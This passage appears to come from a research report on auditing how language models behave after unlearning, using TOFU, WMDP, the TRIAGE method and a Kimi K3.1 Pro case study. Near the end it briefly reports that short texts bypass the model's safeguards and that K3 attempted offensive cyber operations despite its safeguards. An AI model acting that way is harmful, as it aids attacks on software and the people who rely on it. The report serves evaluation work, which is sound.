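Automatic scores can misjudge an answer. The right answers in TOFU are full sentences that mostly repeat the question, so a reply with the wrong name shares nearly all its words with the right one. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that word overlap and the cosine similarity of sentence vectors gave such wrong answers high scores. Their two better measures, a model that tests whether one sentence implies another and a language model acting as judge, gave them zero.

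But a yes-or-no judge has trouble with partly right answers. In one question, about an author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date, the correct answer is Moshe Ben-David. The retrained model answered Amos Golan. The most revealing answers from the BLUR-NPO model were Yitzhak Ben-David and Yossi Ben-David, which Reisizadeh and colleagues count as successful forgetting. Both names are semantic neighbours of the correct answer, but they also contain the right surname, which isn't in the question. An audit should record partial matches like these separately.

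For WMDP, the judge graded each answer from 1 to 3, where 1 covers anything uninformative, repetitive or unrelated. Gibberish and a bare refusal would both get a 1. The scale works for detecting leaks, but an auditor who wants to know what the model does instead needs finer categories.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor has sorted the free-form answers of the model that unlearned the planets. A neighbour answer names another planet, and a more general answer would be "a gas giant". The forecast and results below are invented.

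| | Refusal | Neighbour | More general | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Observed | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Equal shares | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A simple measure of error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the forecast shares $f_i$ and the observed shares $o_i$:

$$D=\tfrac12\sum_i |o_i-f_i|$$

For the forecast, the differences are 0.05, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.10, so $D = 0.20$. A fifth of the answers would have to change category for the forecast to be exactly right. Giving every category an equal share would have resulted in $D = 0.25$. The forecast correctly identified the most common category but was only slightly more accurate overall than equal shares.

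Even that small advantage of 0.05 could be due to chance. With 100 independent answers, its standard error is about 0.10, twice the advantage. The auditor would need roughly 1,600 independent answers for the advantage to equal two standard errors. Repeated samples from one question don't count as independent, so the auditor needs many questions as well as many samples.

Sorting errors can reverse the result. If the automatic judge mislabels a fifth of the neighbours as more general answers, the observed shares become 0.10, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. The forecast's error then rises to 0.30, while the error for equal shares falls to 0.20. The forecast now looks worse than assuming equal shares, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Two people should sort some of the answers by hand, and the auditor should report how often they disagree with each other and with the judge.

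The equal-shares baseline is also easy to beat. A fairer baseline would be a forecast based only on the removal method, such as "mostly refusals" for a model trained to decline. Matching the overall shares is easier than predicting which question gets which answer. The damaged LLaVA models, for example, matched patients' error counts but did not necessarily fail on the same pictures. The auditor should therefore also count how often the model gives the exact answer predicted, such as "Saturn".

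The "other" category deserves the closest reading because it was twice as large as forecast. If its answers are harmless nonsense, the forecast was merely inaccurate, but a better score on the other three categories wouldn't make up for dangerous answers here.

### Finding a model to compare with

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) notes that retraining a modern language model from scratch is generally infeasible. On the TOFU benchmark, researchers need only repeat a short final round of training, but dangerous biology is scattered through the whole training set, so excluding it would require full retraining.

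Some alternatives take less compute than retraining the full model without the removed material. A developer could train two small models, one with the material and one without, and compare their outputs, though a small model's substitutes may differ from a large one's. A developer who added the material late in training could return to a version from before it was added and repeat only the rest of training without it. For image classifiers, a forecast that favours classes similar to the removed one approximates the results of retraining fairly well, but nobody has an equivalent for open-ended answers.

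One reference model may also be too few, because retrained networks can make different errors. If three reference models give three different wrong names, a fourth from the unlearned model is no cause for concern. An auditor with no reference model can still report what the unlearned model does, but can't tell how much of it is ordinary guessing.

### Where the changes inside the model fall

Asking questions everywhere is impossible, so it would help to know which subjects a removal has disturbed. Ataee and Triantafillou's TRIAGE looks for signs of this inside the model, using three collections of text:

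- Forget text, on the subject to be removed.
- Adjacent text, from the same field but covering knowledge the model should keep.
- General text, in this case Wikipedia articles.

For each collection $C$, the main measure starts from how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight $\theta_i$. It is the average squared gradient of the loss $L$:

$$F_i(C;\theta)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

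TRIAGE then compares the original model $\theta$ with the unlearned model $\theta'$:

$$\Delta(C)=\frac{\|F(C;\theta)-F(C;\theta')\|}{\|F(C;\theta)\|}\times 100\%$$

In an invented model with two weights, sensitivities of (4, 3) before and (4, 2) after would give a change of 1/5, or 20%. Ataee and Triantafillou sort each unlearned model into one of four groups, applying these rules in order:

1. **No-op:** the change is below 1.5% on all three collections, so the method did almost nothing.
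2. **Globally destructive:** the change on general text is above 1% and at least three quarters as large as the larger of the other two changes.
3. **Partially localized:** the forget text changed more than the adjacent text.
4. **Collateral dominant:** the adjacent text changed at least as much as the forget text.

Of the 12 methods they applied to Llama 3.1 8B with WMDP, three were no-op, one was partially localized, four were collateral dominant and four were globally destructive. The table shows one or two examples from each group. Its last two columns give the drop in multiple-choice accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy. The adjacent subjects are virology, college biology and computer security, tested with MMLU questions.

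| Method | Group | Change, forget | Change, adjacent | Change, general | Accuracy drop, forget | Accuracy drop, adjacent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obliviate | No-op | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.93% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| RMU | Partially localized | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| NPO | Collateral dominant | 6.06% | 12.24% | 1.85% | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| DPO | Collateral dominant | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | 9.3% | 6.6% |
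| Gradient ascent | Globally destructive | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | 55.1% | 57.4% |

Gradient ascent shows why the general text is worth including. It reduced accuracy on the forget questions to chance, which alone would look like successful removal, but the model's performance on everything else collapsed too.

For the collateral-dominant methods, the internal measure and the accuracy scores don't match. NPO and DPO lowered accuracy more on the forget questions than on the adjacent ones, but caused larger internal changes on the adjacent text. Across all 12 methods, the difference between forget and adjacent text in internal change was almost uncorrelated with the difference in accuracy loss (−0.13). Ataee and Triantafillou leave open whether the internal changes have no visible consequences or the accuracy test missed damage.

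The perplexity figures support the second explanation, at least for NPO. After NPO, the model's perplexity on adjacent text rose by a factor of about $10^{30}$, although it lost only 16.4% of its accuracy there. A model can apparently still choose the right letter on a virology question while giving ordinary sentences about virology almost no probability. Its free-form answers on these neighbouring subjects would probably be badly damaged, but TRIAGE doesn't collect such answers.

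The same removal method can fall into different groups on different models. RMU was partially localized on the Llama models, collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B and no-op on the much larger Qwen3-32B. Even on Llama 3.1 8B, the margins of error for RMU's forget and adjacent changes overlap, so its classification as the only localized method is uncertain. On TOFU, most methods caused almost no internal change, which could mean that they failed or that removing a few lightly learned facts takes only a small adjustment.

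TRIAGE can help an auditor decide where to ask more questions, but it can't predict what replaces the removed knowledge, and a large internal change doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. After DPO, for instance, the adjacent subjects need a close look even though the model's accuracy on them is good. The measure depends on the text the auditor feeds in, so it could miss a change that appears only with another style of prompt.

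### When the forecast narrows the search

An auditor who expects the model to say "Saturn" will tend to write questions that "Saturn" could answer, and to read unclear replies as references to Saturn. The forecast then appears to succeed partly because the auditor didn't test for other behaviours. An auditor working this way could easily miss a switch to Vietnamese or refusals written as computer code.

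As a safeguard, someone who hasn't seen the forecast can write a fixed share of the prompts, perhaps half. These should cover everyday requests in several styles and languages. Rare behaviours also take many prompts to find. If a behaviour occurs on one prompt in 300, an auditor needs about 900 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The forecast is still useful here because it defines what counts as a surprise. The auditor should use it to guide part of the search and report the results of that part separately from the rest.

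### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers currently publish little of this, as a recently deployed model shows. The Chinese lab Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier K3 with much more training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise during this training. The company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Moonshot removed both for the public release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

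Moonshot then tested how often the model could exploit real software flaws, allowing three attempts per task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the older K3 33.3%. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

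This was data filtering rather than unlearning, and it gave Moonshot a nearly identical model that did learn the material, which most audits lack. But neither Constantin nor Maier reports what the released model did on the tasks it failed, and nobody else appears to have published it. The model may have declined, given up, worked on the wrong flaw, or repaired the flaw instead of exploiting it. Repair would be a natural guess because the model kept its training in ordinary coding, but all four count equally as failures in a pass rate.

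The closest outside evidence concerns refusals. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Without the unfiltered version for comparison, we can't tell what the data removal did, and the refusals may come from separate safety training. The same model solved 81% of Moonshot's hacking tasks, so it evidently didn't refuse most of those. An auditor who asked only direct questions would have misjudged how it behaves as an agent. British and American government testers had seen a related problem with K3 in July 2026. According to NIST, the US standards institute, K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

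The released weights are now on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so outsiders with enough computing power could collect and sort the model's answers. They would still lack the unfiltered version, which Moonshot has good reason to keep private. Moonshot could run both versions on the same tasks and pick out those that only the unfiltered one solved. There must be at least 9.5 such tasks in every 100, and more if the released version solved some that the unfiltered one failed. Sorting the released model's responses to those tasks would show what replaced the missing skill, without further training.
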